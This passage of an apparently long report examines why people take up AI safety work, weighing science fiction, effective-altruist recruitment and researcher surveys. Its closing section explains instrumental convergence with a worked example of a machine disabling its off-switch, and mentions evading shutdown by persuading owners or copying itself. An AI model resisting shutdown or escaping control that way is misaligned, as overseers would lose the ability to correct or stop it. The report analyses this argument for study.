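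The poster was about science fiction stories featuring exploding stars, so people who hate the genre had less reason to stop and read it. Stanway thinks most of those who didn't respond never noticed it among some 180 posters in a crowded hall. Of the 643 people who attended in person, 404 left no sticker. If none of those 404 felt any influence from science fiction, the share influenced would be 164 out of 643, or 26%. If all of them did, it would be 88%.

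The stickers, though, show only how many astronomers believe that science fiction influenced them. Stanway calls the result strong statistical evidence that it influences people to take up careers in astronomy, which goes further than the method allows. Some of her Warwick colleagues commented that their interest in science had come first. One wrote that science fiction plays up to the wonder they had felt at five, reading books about the planets. Several, more often the senior ones, said that the Apollo landings or factual programmes such as Carl Sagan's *Cosmos* had affected them more than any fiction. Stanway thinks astronomy and science fiction probably appeal to the same people because both try to extend our understanding of the universe.

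The answer also depends heavily on what people are asked. Stanway cites a 2019 survey by Orthia of 575 people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*, of whom 69% had at least a bachelor's-level education in a scientific subject. Between 75% and 78% of those who answered said their interest in the programme had made no difference to their education or career. Orthia asked about one series, whereas Stanway asked about a whole genre and included "life choices", which could mean almost anything.

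Nobody put up the same poster at a conference for another profession, such as accounting. Stanway's only comparison with the public is science fiction's share of cinema takings, typically between 10% and 20%. That share doesn't show how many people like the genre, because someone who loves science fiction can still buy most of their tickets for comedies. Without a proper comparison, the 93% might reflect something about astronomers or just about educated British people who grew up with *Star Wars*.

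### What people remember, and what they don't

Both studies depend on what adults remember about their younger selves. This can introduce recall bias, in which someone's present situation affects which parts of the past they remember or report. A roboticist thinking about how her career began will easily remember the robot stories she read, because they fit the work she does now. If she had become a vet, she might have read the same stories but traced her career to a dog instead. People are also more likely to mention a book than a good maths teacher if the interviewer has come to talk about literature.

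Such interviews leave out people whose reading did not lead them into the field. In a review for the Johnson County Library (2019), a reader recalls wanting as a child to be a robot psychologist like Asimov's Susan Calvin, and having grown up "with no robots in sight". Dillon's roboticist had the same ambition, also inspired by Asimov. Someone who studies only AI researchers will miss readers like this one, and will therefore overestimate how reliably reading Asimov leads people to become roboticists.

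People can also overlook science fiction's influence on them. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology, about what AI and robots might bring. Only eight said that science fiction had not influenced their view, but seven of those eight had brought it up without prompting during the interview. Overall, 50 of the 60 did so, although 45 had said they didn't like the genre. One student who hadn't seen *The Terminator* said "even I am influenced by it". Students may mention a film without believing it, for instance citing *The Matrix* because it saves a long explanation. Still, if people can't say reliably whether they draw on science fiction, the results of a survey that asks them to rate its influence on their careers are doubtful.

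The Budapest students also complicate any comparison of readers with non-readers. They had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from jokes, memes and friends, so there may be hardly anyone who hasn't heard of it. If everyone has heard of it, that can't explain why a few people worry. Any effect of reading science fiction would have to come from something only keen readers get, such as long practice in taking strange premises seriously.

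Vicsek and Pinter asked their students what futures with AI they could imagine and, separately, what they expected to happen. Most could easily describe a terrible future, but they described a good one only vaguely, as a world with more robot vacuum cleaners. Yet they thought the terrible future was exaggerated, and typically put it 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because films seemed so unfairly negative about it. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film plot. Fiction had made a terrible future easy to picture without making it seem likely or urgent, and someone who changes career over AI needs to believe that it is both likely and urgent.

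The researchers interviewed half the students in 2021–22 and the other half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT came out. The later group relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, though some said AI's progress made the films look less far-fetched. This fits the accounts of Hinton and Bengio, who had known the argument for years before the technology made the danger feel close.

Where documents exist, researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to trace the role of literature in his life and work. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) collects references to science fiction in research papers on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Some of the papers describe a design method in which researchers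 write fiction to come up with ideas. In others the reference is more decorative, such as a remark that companion robots once found only in science fiction are becoming real. Astronomers make decorative references too. Stanway lists a program for modelling supernovae called TARDIS and a survey of early galaxies called BoRG. The name BoRG is good evidence that someone in the team watched *Star Trek*, but we can't tell from it whether they would have studied galaxies anyway.

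### Experiments on attitudes

An experiment doesn't rely on people's memories and avoids self-selection, because the experimenter decides who sees what. The best-known experiment on intelligent machines concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents complain that the name exploits people's memories of films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested this claim for a paper published in 2018 and explained the results in Good Authority.

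Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Half first answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, which was meant to put killer robots on their minds. The other half answered those questions after giving their opinion of the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. Neither the name nor the order of the questions made a significant difference across the whole sample. When people explained their opposition in their own words, they gave moral and tactical objections, and few mentioned science fiction.

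But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and those who had seen the most were even more opposed if the film questions came first. This is probably the best experimental evidence for the shared-background explanation, since many AI researchers have presumably seen a lot of science fiction. It suggests that being reminded of science fiction films affects only the people who have seen many of them.

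The evidence is also rather thin. Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched over the years, so heavy viewers may differ from other people in many ways that affect their view of weapons. The most devoted fans are a small part of the sample, and an effect found only in a subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one found in everybody. A person can also object to an autonomous weapon while being sure that it will do exactly what its owners want.

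Pictures of evil machines seem to have no more effect than the name does. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil, 2021) reports an experiment in another national survey. Some people saw images of menacing AIs from films, others saw virtual assistants or friendly robots, and others saw no image. The images had no effect on opinions about developing, funding or banning AI, but people who read a passage presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as Pandora's box. This gives some support to the view that arguments matter more than films, though showing people a still picture of a robot is a weak test of how a two-hour film affects them.

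In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch the whole of either *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his robot carer, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a time machine. None of the students had seen or heard of either film. Afterwards they rated how clear an idea they had of robots that look after old people, and how willing they would be to use one. On a five-point scale, students who watched the robot film scored about one point higher for clarity but only 0.16 points higher for willingness, and the latter difference could easily be due to chance. Both differences were almost the same about two weeks later.

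Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, in which people with a clearer idea of the robot are more likely to feel that it fits their lives, and those who feel this are more willing to use it. Only the film was randomly assigned, however, so the later steps are correlations. The more useful result here is that one film gave people a definite idea of a machine, which they still had a fortnight later, without clearly changing whether they wanted the machine. This closely resembles the strongest version of the shared-background explanation, in which a story makes a strange idea familiar to a child, who judges it later.

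With so few students, Appel and colleagues could have missed a real change in attitude. Their figures are compatible with anything from a third of a point less willingness to two thirds of a point more. They also point out that a film in which the technology is a dangerous result of human pride might have had a different effect.

More recent work suggests that science fiction fans are both more hopeful and more fearful about AI than other people. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. Science fiction viewing predicted both support for AI art and the belief that these programs will take artists' jobs and steal their styles. This is a correlation, and people keen on technology may simply watch more science fiction and have more opinions about AI. But the result is consistent with Farrell's claim that the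 same stories feed both longing and dread.

### What would settle it

All the experiments tested students or the general public. Other research also tends to neglect scientists. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research up to 2025, only briefly discusses the genre's potential to inspire research. A version of Stanway's survey for AI researchers would be cheap and could avoid her main difficulties. The organisers could pick names at random from the author list of a large machine-learning conference and invite those people to a survey about careers, without mentioning science fiction. They could ask about the danger from AI before asking about books, so that nobody felt obliged to make the two sets of answers consistent.

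The survey would need at least two comparison groups. One would be people with similar schooling who went into other fields, to test whether science fiction brings people into AI. Another would be AI researchers who are not worried about AI but have the same training as those who are and have met the same arguments, to test whether science fiction makes researchers worry. Without these groups, the organisers would probably find that most people in AI safety grew up on science fiction and overlook that most of their opponents did too, since the genre is popular with engineers of every opinion.

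That popularity also makes a survey harder, because if 93% of AI researchers like science fiction, as Stanway's astronomers do, few people will be left to compare with the fans. If 60% of fans and 50% of the others worry about AI, the organisers would need about 210 people who don't like the genre, and so about 3,000 respondents in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would do better to ask how much people had read by the age of sixteen and which books, including a few invented titles on the list to identify people who exaggerate.

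None of this removes recall bias, which researchers can avoid only by collecting evidence earlier. Brewer and others have used panel data, collected by questioning the same people more than once, to study science fiction viewing and opinions about AI. A proper study of careers would require questioning people as teenagers and again twenty years later. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter combined interviews with observation of campaigners against autonomous weapons at their own events, which at least records how people use stories as they work.

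To test receptiveness directly, a university could give a randomly chosen half of the students in an introductory computing course a novel about a machine that escapes its makers, and the other half a novel about something else. A month later, all of them would read the same essay on the danger from AI and say how convincing they found it. If the first group found it more convincing, that would be the first real support for the main claim of the shared-background explanation. If there was no difference, defenders of the explanation could fairly answer that reading one novel at nineteen is a poor substitute for reading many in childhood.

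Old university applications might be the best source. For decades, British applicants have had to write a statement explaining why they want to study their subject, and many of today's AI researchers wrote one at seventeen. They were trying to impress an admissions tutor, so some will have named a more respectable book than the one they loved. But hardly any had heard of AI safety, and none could have known which side of the argument they would end up on.

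## How people in AI safety say they came to it

Several organisations have asked people in AI safety how they came to it, though nobody has gone through those old university applications. Most wanted to recruit more people, so they asked which website, course or friend had led people to the field, and seldom asked what they had read as children.

### 217 origin stories

Open Philanthropy ran the most detailed of these surveys in 2020. It asked its advisers to suggest people who did or might do longtermist work and had come to the advisers' attention since 2017. Reducing the danger from AI is a large part of such work, though some respondents probably cared more about pandemics. Respondents wrote a paragraph or two on their "origin story" and described how they had first learned about effective altruism (EA) or "EA-adjacent" ideas, which mostly meant rationality and Nick Bostrom's writing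 on existential risk. A researcher read the answers and gave each person up to three labels.

In 79 of 217 cases (36%), someone the respondent knew played a part in their first encounter with AI safety. Personal contact was the most common label even when counting only the cases where that person was central, about 26% of the total. No introducer was mentioned more than twice, so a few charismatic recruiters can't explain the result. The other 64% first encountered the ideas without a friend or relative, though some heard about them in a lecture or at a student group's event.

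One of the labels was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction in which Harry, raised by an Oxford professor, investigates magic by experiment. It isn't about AI, but many of its readers went on to LessWrong. A somewhat larger share of Open Phil's respondents had come through the novel or LessWrong than in a broader survey of effective altruists that year. When a friend had casually recommended the novel and the respondent loved it, read it all and ended up on LessWrong, the researcher credited the novel, but admits this may be inconsistent.

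The novel doesn't fit neatly into either main explanation. It is a movement text by the movement's best-known writer, but it is also fantasy fiction, and people who finish a work of hundreds of thousands of words probably already liked both science and fantastic stories. That taste may have made them more receptive to the argument about AI, or it may just have brought them to the website where people were making it.

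Half the respondents were 20 or younger when they first encountered these ideas, and 27% were 18 or younger. The median year of first encounter was 2015. The whole explanation may be that university students have time to read and few commitments to give up. But most of these people had grown up before any movement reached them, so something earlier could have shaped how they reacted.

Thirteen respondents (6%) described finding two parts of this world separately, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later learning that they were connected. The researcher thinks the true figure is probably much higher, since nobody asked about it. Chance recruitment is a poor explanation for why someone would find both parts independently. These people were more likely already looking for something of the kind.

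None of this shows when anyone began to worry about AI. If a respondent had worried about AI since age ten and found GiveWell at twenty, Open Phil would have recorded GiveWell.

### Who hands out the questionnaire

The EA Survey covers the whole movement, including people who work only on malaria or animal welfare. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that roughly 1,850 people answered the 2024 edition. When asked to choose from a list where they first heard of EA, they most often chose personal contacts (17.9%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and a book, article or blog post (12.7%). Only about five of the 111 people who named a book named Yudkowsky's novel, although others mentioned it under LessWrong.

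The organisers also recorded how people had reached the questionnaire, and 18.5% had come from 80,000 Hours. Without those people, the share who had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. Many others had come from Scott Alexander's blog, *Astral Codex Ten*, and without them the share who had first heard of EA there fell from 8.4% to 4.6%. So a large part of each channel's apparent importance depended on who had shared the link.

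A survey posted on the forums of effective altruism (EA) and rationalism can overstate how many people came to AI safety through those movements. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, and half of them came through the movements. If 40% of that half answer the survey but only 5% of the others do, the researcher gets 200 replies from the first group and 25 from the second. The researcher then reports that 89% of the field came through the movements, when the true figure is 50%.

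### Eleven researchers, and a survey of personalities

Around 2022, an interviewer for a project at Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety work, spoke to eleven AI safety researchers about the skills they needed and the paths they had taken. All eleven knew of effective altruism or rationalism, and most were active in at least one. Three said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had particularly influenced their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours.

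Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a survey of about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, found that 12% claimed to have heard of EA, but estimated that only 1–2% really had. Eleven out of eleven is too far above either figure to be luck. However, Nonlinear belongs to the same community as the people it interviewed, and the interviewer warns that they are not a random sample.

The short biographies accompanying the interviews are more informative than the totals. Several mention an interest in ethics that came before AI. Dan Hendrycks read Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, a demanding work of moral philosophy, in high school. Scott Emmons took an ethics course in his first year at university and read Peter Singer, and Stephen Casper had been interested in effective altruism since high school. Others began with a scientific question. John Wentworth had spent years thinking about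 the nature of agency outside AI when he noticed that AI safety researchers were publishing work very like his own.

No novel appears in these accounts apart from Yudkowsky's. The interviewer included a high-school philosophy book, though an advocate of the shared-background explanation could fairly say that a paragraph of career history leaves no room for childhood. For at least some of these people, moral seriousness seems more likely than robots to be the earlier cause.

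AE Studio, a technology company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists in 2024. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to give AI systems the right goals.) The company recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. It asked about age, politics, personality, moral values and opinions on research, but its write-up includes no question about how respondents entered the field.

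One commenter suspected that the respondents were junior and not very involved. AE Studio answered that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work, and that the sample included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This is a reasonable defence of the respondents' credentials, but it doesn't address the sample's bias towards the movements, because someone at OpenAI who never reads LessWrong would not have seen the post.

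### Julia Wise and the California tech guys

Personal accounts can show the order in which things happened. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (2022), Julia Wise describes reading a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011, when she was already a committed effective altruist who cared about global health. She could see how a badly designed AI "might be the end of everything", but she didn't want money to go towards preventing it.

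She gives several reasons, some of which she recognised only later. AI safety would compete with global health. The only practical step seemed to be giving money to Yudkowsky's institute, whose work she didn't understand. The people involved all seemed to be "California tech guys", which was not her culture. She also thought the end of everything might not be so bad, given how much suffering there was, and has since noticed that this thought gets stronger when she is depressed.

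Six years later, a friend and colleague of Wise's who had once worked at an early version of the institute became very worried that advanced AI might come soon. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit who had pledged to give away part of her income, and Wise thought of her as "My People". Wise began to take the danger seriously. When she looked at the field again, she found more that she could understand, such as work on AI policy. Having children had also given her a gut feeling that they must have long and healthy lives.

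In 2011 Wise knew the argument and was already in the movement, but she didn't feel she belonged with the people making the argument, and she thinks this kept her from giving it a proper hearing. Her case gives some support to the shared-background explanation, because if an unfamiliar culture can put a reader off, a familiar one can presumably draw a reader in. A programmer who grew up on the same books and jokes as the LessWrong crowd would not have had to wait, as Wise did, for a lawyer from Detroit before taking the argument seriously.

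Wise's account is only one case, though, and between 2011 and 2017 AI improved a great deal and more people she could respect began to worry. Her account also shows that people may do little differently after changing their minds. She became more willing to give to AI safety and encouraged others to consider working on global catastrophes, but she kept giving to global health and stayed in her job.

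In 2024 Spencer Becker-Kahn, who had grown more sceptical about AI risk, commented that Wise's story supports the opposite of its intended lesson. Wise wanted readers to listen to people outside their own subculture, but she had changed her mind only when someone from her own subculture was worried. He thought she had paid more attention to an emotional appeal than to the arguments. Wise agreed, replying that people do choose which arguments to look into for arbitrary and tribal reasons, and that she wished she had had a better way to choose.

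Becker-Kahn's objection doesn't settle the matter against Wise, because choosing which argument to examine is different from judging it. Wise's friend got her to look at the argument again, but she might still have found it unconvincing.

### A game, a degree and a discussion club

A data scientist in Finland came across the idea in 2016, as a 25-year-old computer science student, when she took part in a role-playing game about hackers who contact a superintelligent AI. Her character, who was dying, released the AI after it promised to remember her for ever. The organisers explained afterwards that a real AI researcher's thought experiment had inspired the game. She had enjoyed it, and was glad to think that nobody would actually have to worry about such a thing.

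Her studies made her more confident of this. She learned that AI was statistics and programming, and her professors taught her that the real dangers were bias, surveillance, weapons and lost jobs. In 2018 a friend revived the university's effective altruism club, and she went along partly to keep seeing her friends. Members told her about the danger from AI. She borrowed *Superintelligence*, found it boring and took it back to the library.

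But she liked the club, and its interest in AI kept bothering her. Eventually she read *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and took an introductory course. In 2022 she still had no settled opinion, and she had noticed she was afraid of concluding that the danger didn't matter.

She had the story, the computing and the arguments, but together they did not make her worried. The club kept her working on the question for four years, when she would otherwise have dropped it after one dull book. Her fear of reaching the wrong conclusion also suggests a problem with every survey of people who stayed, since some may report more conviction than they have because their friends are convinced.

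Alex Turner, one of Nonlinear's eleven, moved much faster. He read Yudkowsky's novel at college in 2016 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, during his doctorate in AI. He credits the argument in Bostrom's book with convincing him that the problem was serious. He studied the mathematics on his own, got to know researchers in the field, won an internship in 2018 and changed his topic and supervisor.

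### Since ChatGPT

In most of these accounts, people entered the field through blogs and books before the end of 2022. LessWrong was already becoming a less common starting point by then. In 2014, 39.1% of EA Survey respondents had first heard of EA there, but by 2024 the share was below 10%. Over the same decade, the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours rose from between 3% and 5% to almost 16%, and to 24.6% among the newest members.

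Courses have grown even faster. BlueDot Impact had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, trained 3,500 people in 2024 and reports over 10,000 for 2026. The research fellowship MATS received 2,210 completed applications for its summer 2026 cohort, up from 1,184 four cohorts earlier, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* About 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample had been involved for less than two years in early 2024, which means many of them arrived around or after the release of ChatGPT.

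However, someone who names a course as their way into AI safety may already have been interested in it. Dewi, a co-founder of BlueDot, reviewed its 2022 course and counted 105 participants who began working on AI safety afterwards. He attributed about 20 of those moves to the course. The other 85 people were already interested, and the course only helped them start sooner.

MATS has the richest recent data, but it collected them to improve its selection of applicants. MATS (2026) found that, among references, those from people at AI safety organisations were most strongly associated with success. The application form also asked people to rank risks from AI, and a score from 0 to 100 measured how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by this score and 3.8%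 in the bottom fifth.

The score modestly predicts who is shortlisted. In a random pair of one shortlisted applicant and one who was not, the shortlisted applicant has the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score may also measure knowledge as much as agreement. Even so, if a survey finds that MATS fellows think alike, part of the reason may be that applicants who thought that way had a better chance of getting in.

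On its application form, MATS asks how long applicants have been involved with AI safety and in what programmes, but not where they first heard of it. Its alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 replies, asked what the fellowship had done for them. Respondents most often mentioned research skills (32), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). MATS warns that the replies come disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. Gaps in the evidence are common across training programmes. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 of them, found that none had published a comparison group and only two gave a response rate for their surveys.

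Newer entrants seem to be a more mixed group. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with people who, unlike Open Phil's twenty-year-olds, had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, consulting and technology. The head of the organisation that runs LessWrong has complained that half the people finishing MATS can't explain why AI might be an existential risk. A director of MATS disputes this, but agrees that mentors now care more about research ability than about strategy. If the complaint is even partly right, some people now take jobs in AI safety without first becoming worried about existential risk, which was rare when the field had few jobs and little prestige.

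### What the surveys didn't ask

These samples are small and skewed. In October 2026 BlueDot Impact published an estimate that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. A random sample of 200 would be quite informative, so the skew matters more than the size. Nearly all the respondents came through forums, advisers or programmes that belong to the movements, so the surveys are bound to make the movements look important.

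The movements are probably important all the same, because people can't take up a problem they have never heard of, and for years the movements were the main place to hear of AI alignment. Vael Gates, another of Nonlinear's eleven, interviewed close to 100 researchers before ChatGPT was released, and *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that only 39% of them had heard of it.

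But a channel can be real and still explain only part of why someone took up AI safety. Open Phil's published figures, for example, don't show how many respondents had read Asimov as children. When the organisers of another online survey asked people when they had first heard about AI safety, one reader objected that there was no such day, and asked whether science fiction counted. The reader had grown up on it, including *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's 1947 story about robots that protect people so thoroughly that nobody may do anything.

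Openness, the personality trait that covers curiosity and a liking for new ideas, may be another earlier cause. The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed scored higher on it than the general population. Open people may both enjoy science fiction and be willing to listen to strange arguments about AI. If so, a survey that added a question about childhood reading would need to measure personality too.

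Open Phil's respondents have already written accounts of how they came to the field, and a researcher with access could count how many mention a novel, a film or a first computer. A low count would be weaker evidence than a high one, because the respondents had only a paragraph or two and were writing for an organisation that funds longtermist work.

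## What separates the worried from the unworried

A survey of AI safety workers includes only people who have already taken up the subject, so it can't show how they differ from colleagues who heard the same arguments and weren't worried. Some of the fiercest critics of AI safety make a useful comparison, because they have much the same background as the people they criticise.

### Andreessen and the accelerationists

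As a student, Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, and he later co-founded one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He thinks it is no more likely than a toaster to come alive and want to kill us, because it did not evolve in the struggle to survive that gave living things aims of their own.

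Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* ends with a list of "patron saints". It includes Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts frightened Bill Joy, and the mathematician John von Neumann, who, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, spoke of an approaching singularity in human history. So Andreessen admires people who gave the worried some of their ideas. But he treats "existential risk" as a slogan in a long campaign against technology, and argues that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

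The list also includes Based Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc). Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google and then started a chip company called Extropic. The movement's founding notes, from 2022, begin with the thermodynamic claim that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture and use more energy, as living things and economies do. On this view, intelligence will therefore keep spreading, and people should stop getting in its way. The notes express no special loyalty to biological life.

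An Extropian of the early 1990s would have been comfortable with all this. But even if physics favours the spread of intelligence, it doesn't follow that any humans will be left, or that we should be content if none are. Many people in AI safety also expect a superintelligence to spread through the galaxy, and that prospect is what worries them.

Andreessen is calm because he thinks AI will remain a tool. An accelerationist who takes the founding notes literally may expect machines to replace us, and may not mind very much. Someone who grew up on the same books as Eliezer Yudkowsky could hold either position.

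### LeCun and Hinton

Yann LeCun's background is even closer to that of one of the worried, Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, helped develop the same kind of neural networks, and shared the Turing Award with him. As a boy he saw *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew, and he has often named it as a favourite film. Yet in 2023 he told the BBC that fears that AI threatens humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

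In the essay that began LeCun's dispute with Stuart Russell, LeCun and Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. Humans have that wish, they wrote, because our ancestors competed for rank within groups. In their view, engineers choose a machine's goals, so they can leave out the wish to dominate and build in restraints. LeCun has also long argued that language models alone won't lead to human-level AI. If he is right, engineers would have more time to get the restraints right.

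LeCun and Hinton disagree about how soon machines will outdo people and how hard it will be to keep such machines obedient. Childhood films, training and decades of work on neural networks don't separate them. LeCun worked for Meta when he spoke to the BBC, and a critic could attribute his calm to that, but Hinton became worried despite working for Google for ten years.

### What a shared background can still explain

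Farrell describes two camps that both descend from science fiction. A shared background like this can explain what both camps take for granted, but not why someone joined one rather than the other.

The best defence of the shared-background explanation is that LeCun and Hinton are the wrong people to compare. Suppose two brothers grow up in a devout family, and one becomes a priest while the other writes pamphlets against religion. Their upbringing may well explain why both care so much about religion when most of their neighbours hardly think about it, even though it doesn't explain why they disagree. Similarly, science fiction might explain why some technologists argue about superintelligence while others ignore it.

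If this reply is right, keen readers of science fiction should be common among both the most worried and the most dismissive technologists, and rarer among those who have never given the matter much thought. Researchers could test this. A weakness of the reply is that some critics may have joined the argument only because other people's warnings threatened their work. An AI researcher who has never read science fiction might still object to a call to halt AI research.

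Fiction also gives unworried researchers scenarios to reject. A team at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI. One respondent, whom Karanam quotes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, was worried about how people use much stupider AI for their own benefit, not about a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario".

### What AI researchers at large think

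Andreessen and LeCun are famous partly for their strong opinions, and surveys of ordinary AI researchers find much less certainty. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analyses the 2,778 responses it received in October 2023. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 5%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a later round, and its subtitle summarises respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

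The UCL survey seems to contradict this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest ever conducted, with more than 4,000 researchers. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, dates it to summer 2024. Of the 3,718 answers that Karanam and her colleagues sorted by hand, only 3.4% named existential risk as the main worry, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were more common.

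The two results are compatible, because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity may still name misinformation as their main worry, since it is already happening. So most AI researchers seem to accept that the danger is possible without being preoccupied by it. This report is mainly about the few per cent for whom it is the main worry.

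Both surveys could also have attracted an unrepresentative group of respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, helped pay for the AI Impacts survey.

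In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk and that 15% of the people it contacted took part, compared with 4% for UCL. It cites a very small poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of those who didn't respond stayed away because of their opinions, though it doubts the share is that high. Even if it were, and all of those people would have answered zero, the true median would be roughly the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which is also 5%.

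But the median is so stable partly because many people gave the same round number. Someone who has hardly considered the question may say "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

### Who is more worried than whom

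Comparisons within the AI Impacts sample are more useful here than its headline figure because everyone answered the same questions. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of extinction or something similar, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them.

This modestly favours the movement explanation, since the movements produced much of the writing on the subject. But the worry could easily have come first, because, as Grace and colleagues point out, people who are already worried have a reason to think about the danger. And if the researchers who had barely considered it gave 5%, they evidently didn't need a movement to persuade them that the danger was possible.

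The results by place of education are harder to reconcile with any of the explanations. In the 2022 survey, researchers who took their first degrees in North America were more likely than others to expect a terrible outcome. That would fit the movement explanation, because the rationalist and effective altruist movements are strongest in English-speaking countries. But a year later, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10% among researchers who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe.

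The 2023 survey deserves more weight because it was nearly four times as large. Asian-educated researchers also expected machines to outperform people at every task about 11 years sooner than the others did, which may explain their greater concern. Worry about AI can't change where someone went to university, so reverse causation is ruled out. But researchers who studied in Asia may also differ from the others in age, specialism or employer.

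The people who had spent longest in their field were less worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if computing culture bred worry. Of those with at least five years in their current field, 54% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 48% of those with at least twenty years. The difference is small, and newcomers may have chosen AI because they already expected it to become powerful. Veterans have also lived through decades of broken promises about AI, which teaches people to discount forecasts.

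### Instrumental convergence

Another way to test the movement explanation is to ask researchers whether they know the movement's central arguments. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, as a means to those goals.

Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and no chance if someone switches it off. If there is a 20% chance that someone will do so, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to fetch coffee, cure cancer or make paperclips. Money and computing power raise the chance of success for most goals too, so a capable machine would have a reason to acquire them.

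The argument assumes that the machine plans ahead and pursues only its goal. LeCun would reply that engineers can give it other goals as well. If they penalise it by 20 percentage points for touching the switch, disabling the switch scores 70 and leaving it alone scores 72, so the machine leaves it alone. People in AI safety answer that a clever machine could find many other ways to avoid being stopped, such as persuading its owners or copying itself elsewhere, and that engineers would need to foresee and penalise each of them. Much of the disagreement is about how hard that would be.

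Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though that statement is easy to accept, and 43% also agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, as instrumental convergence predicts, so some must have accepted the substance of the idea without being familiar with the term.

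Field finds that respondents tend to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned respondents tended to know least about AI safety. For example, Field asked how well respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

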